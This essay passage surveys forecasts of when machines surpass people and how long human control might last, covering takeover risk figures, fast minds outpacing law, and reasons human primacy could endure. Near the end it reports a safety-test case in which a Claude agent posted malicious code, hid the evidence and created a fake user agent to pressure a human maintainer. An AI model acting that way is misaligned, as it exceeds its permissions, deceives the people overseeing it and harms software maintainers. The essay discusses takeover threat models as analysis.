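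Both figures count from today, so they include the wait for superintelligence. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance of takeover imply that machines would take over within the same year in about 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrived. The share in his forecast is probably higher, because the one-in-three figure assumes full speed and the 10% figure doesn't. Either way, he thinks human control could end within months of machines surpassing people.

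### What would happen to people then?

Christiano's definition of a takeover doesn't require anyone to die, but according to Wells, he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if people couldn't keep their environment habitable.

According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This could be true even if most of them die of something else. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for only about a quarter of deaths, so an AI accident could be the most likely cause for someone with a 30% chance of dying in one.

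Moravec, by contrast, predicted a long and comfortable retirement for humans. Barnett forecasts falling wages, but that would not necessarily make people poor, because they might live on something else. None of these writers gives a date by which people who had lost control would become poor or die.

| Interval | Forecaster | Made | Claim | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until machines surpass people | Moravec | 1994 | Robots surpass people by about 2040 | Computers keep getting 1,000 times faster every 20 years |
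| | Christiano | 2014 | More than a 1-in-5 chance of human-level AI in his lifetime | None stated |
| | Tomasik | About 2014 | About a 75% chance of human-level AI within about 300 years | No major disaster |
| | Müller and Bostrom | Published 2016 | 50% chance by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 | Science continues without major disruption |
| | Survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 for every task, by 2116 for all labour | Science continues without major disruption |
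| | *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Median of three years to AGI | Progress slows somewhat in 2026 or 2027 |
| | Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, by naive extrapolation | The speed-up compounds |
| | Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | About a 1-in-3 chance of superintelligence within a year | Developers don't slow down |
| Until people lose influence | Moravec | 1994 | Human voters still in charge around 2050 | Makers build robots that enjoy serving |
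| | Hanson | 1994 | A long emulation era, at least for fast minds | Emulations arrive before human-level AI |
| | Tomasik | About 2014 | A gradual handover, with no date | Advances spread through society |
| | Christiano | 2014 | A gradual loss of influence, with no date | Governments and researchers don't coordinate to stop it |
| | Christiano, in EconoTimes | November 2026 | Takeover risk of 10% in one year and near 50% in three | AI companies take no proactive steps (three-year figure) |
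| Until people lose welfare or life | Moravec | 1994 | A long, comfortable retirement | Voters can keep taxing robot companies |
| | Christiano, in Gibbs | November 2026 | An AI accident is the likeliest cause of death for most of his audience | None stated |

### What does a stable law mean to a fast mind?

All these dates use the human calendar. A mind that runs 260 times faster than a person, like the tiny upload in Hanson's 1994 example, would experience about 1,040 years in a four-year electoral term. The fastest amendment to the US Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18, took 100 days to ratify, or about 71 years for such a mind.

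The economy could speed up too. Christiano noted that the doubling time of world output was about 1,500 years ten thousand years ago, 150 years in the seventeenth century and 15 years in the twentieth. Two more tenfold reductions would bring it to about eight weeks. He didn't think such extrapolations were robust, and growth has departed from the trend since about 1950. But *The Age of Em* suggests that an emulation economy might double roughly every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year.

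At that pace, many ordinary laws would stop working. Suppose a legislature gives people a fixed sum equal to 1% of the economy's output in January. A year later, the same sum is about 0.0002% of output. People can buy as much as before, unless land and energy have become more expensive, but their share has shrunk far faster than it would through the gradual dilution of human wealth. A law that promised them 1% of each month's output would keep their share constant without being amended.

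It is less clear how long the promise itself would last. Caplan's objection to Hanson implied that a legal tradition could be old to fast minds but very young by the calendar. The samurai kept their stipends for over 250 years, but a mind running at 260 times human speed would experience 250 years in less than one calendar year.

But how long a law lasts in calendar time shrinks this much only if the processes that destroy laws speed up as much as thinking does. Persuasion, plotting and changes of belief might, but building an army or opening a mine requires physical work, which takes time however fast the planners think. A legal order among fast minds could therefore lose its supporters in a week and still take years to overthrow by force.

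Memory could be a problem as well. Hanson thought uploads might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If so, the fast minds that agreed to a treaty at one election might all have retired by the next, and younger copies would know the treaty only as history. Penalties would also seem remote, since a fine due in one calendar year would be 260 years away for these minds.

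Lawmakers could give people more time by requiring a five-year delay before any law that reduced human rights took effect. Human voters could use that time to organise against the law and elect a new government. But in those five years, fast machines would have 1,300 years of thinking time to persuade the voters or find a way round the delay. A limit on how fast machines may run, such as Aguirre proposes, would deal with the problem more directly.

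Most machine minds might not run that fast. Hanson expected early uploads to work near human speed because they would have human colleagues and manage processes suited to human speeds. Paying for faster hardware would make more sense once whole communities of uploads had sped up together.

### Why might human primacy last?

Physical work could slow the machines down. A large chip factory takes about three years to build, which would be 780 subjective years for a mind running at 260 times human speed. If machines needed many new factories, mines and power stations before they could do without people, humans might have decades to strengthen their legal position. But better software can run on chips that already exist. In his interview with Patel, Christiano argued that humans might have little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

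Humans could also keep formal power because institutions change slowly. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computers capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 20% chance that such computers would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Asked to assume that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040, many thought these computers' combined capacity for welfare could match a billion people's within five years. But they expected public support for granting the computers full civil rights to remain limited a decade after the first one appeared.

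The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously, which makes their doubts about civil rights for machines more striking. Machines seem unlikely to get the vote quickly. But if a parliament takes ten years to grant it, it might also take that long to notice that its ministries can't work without machines.

The third reason is that people might build machines to defer to them. Moravec pointed to worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers as evidence that nature had already produced willing servants. Tomasik argues that an AI ruler that can reprogram its servants is unlikely to lose power to a rebellion. Human rulers who could reliably reprogram their machines would have the same advantage. Because their machine guards would never grow old or change sides, human primacy could last longer than any dynasty has.

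Current machines aren't reliable enough for this. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports an example Christiano gave from a British government safety test. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer obstructed it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user to support its request. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

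People can probably delay a loss of control by years or decades if they keep running the factories and parliaments. Human primacy could last indefinitely only if the machines reliably defer to people.

### How have the early forecasts done?

Moravec's forecast of 2040 was at least his third. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to match people by the mid-1980s. Around 1978, he did a more careful calculation, which gave another twenty years. Both forecasts were wrong. He then collected 100 data points on the history of computing and made another forecast.

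The hardware part of his 1994 forecast has held up very well. He thought human-level robots of the 2030s would need about 30 trillion calculations a second, and in 2022 a video game graphics card could do roughly 80 trillion. Robots themselves have developed more slowly than he predicted. He expected general-purpose machines in factories and some homes by 2010, but the usual household robot then could only vacuum.

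Moravec also got the order wrong. One of his examples of human-level reasoning was a robot that hears the bath running and works out that it will overflow. Chatbots could make this inference years before any household robot could reliably clean a bath. Moravec had good reason to expect reasoning to come first, because he had himself pointed out that computers played chess at grandmaster level when no robot could handle the pieces as well as a person. His date of 2040 could still turn out about right for physical work and too late for mental work.

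Hanson's scenario depended on emulations arriving before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

Christiano's 2014 prediction of gradual change fits what Mertens and colleagues found in office tasks. He also predicted that four years would eventually bring more change than the previous two hundred. That acceleration hasn't started to show in world economic growth, which is still about 3% a year.

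More recent forecasters have often underestimated the speed of change. In 2015 Tomasik added a note to his essay saying that public concern about AI had arrived far sooner than he had imagined. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to multiply the speed of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated about 2. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026.

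All of these checks concern the time until machines surpass people. Forecasts of how long people will stay in charge afterwards can't be checked yet, and success at predicting computer speeds is weak evidence that someone can predict politics.

Christiano's one-year forecasts can be checked in November 2027. If no takeover has happened by then, a 10% forecast of one will have lost little credibility. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence is easier to test. A reader might now think the true chance is equally likely to be one in three or one in a hundred. If AI development continues at full speed for the year without producing superintelligence, she should lower her confidence in Christiano's figure from 50% to about 40%.
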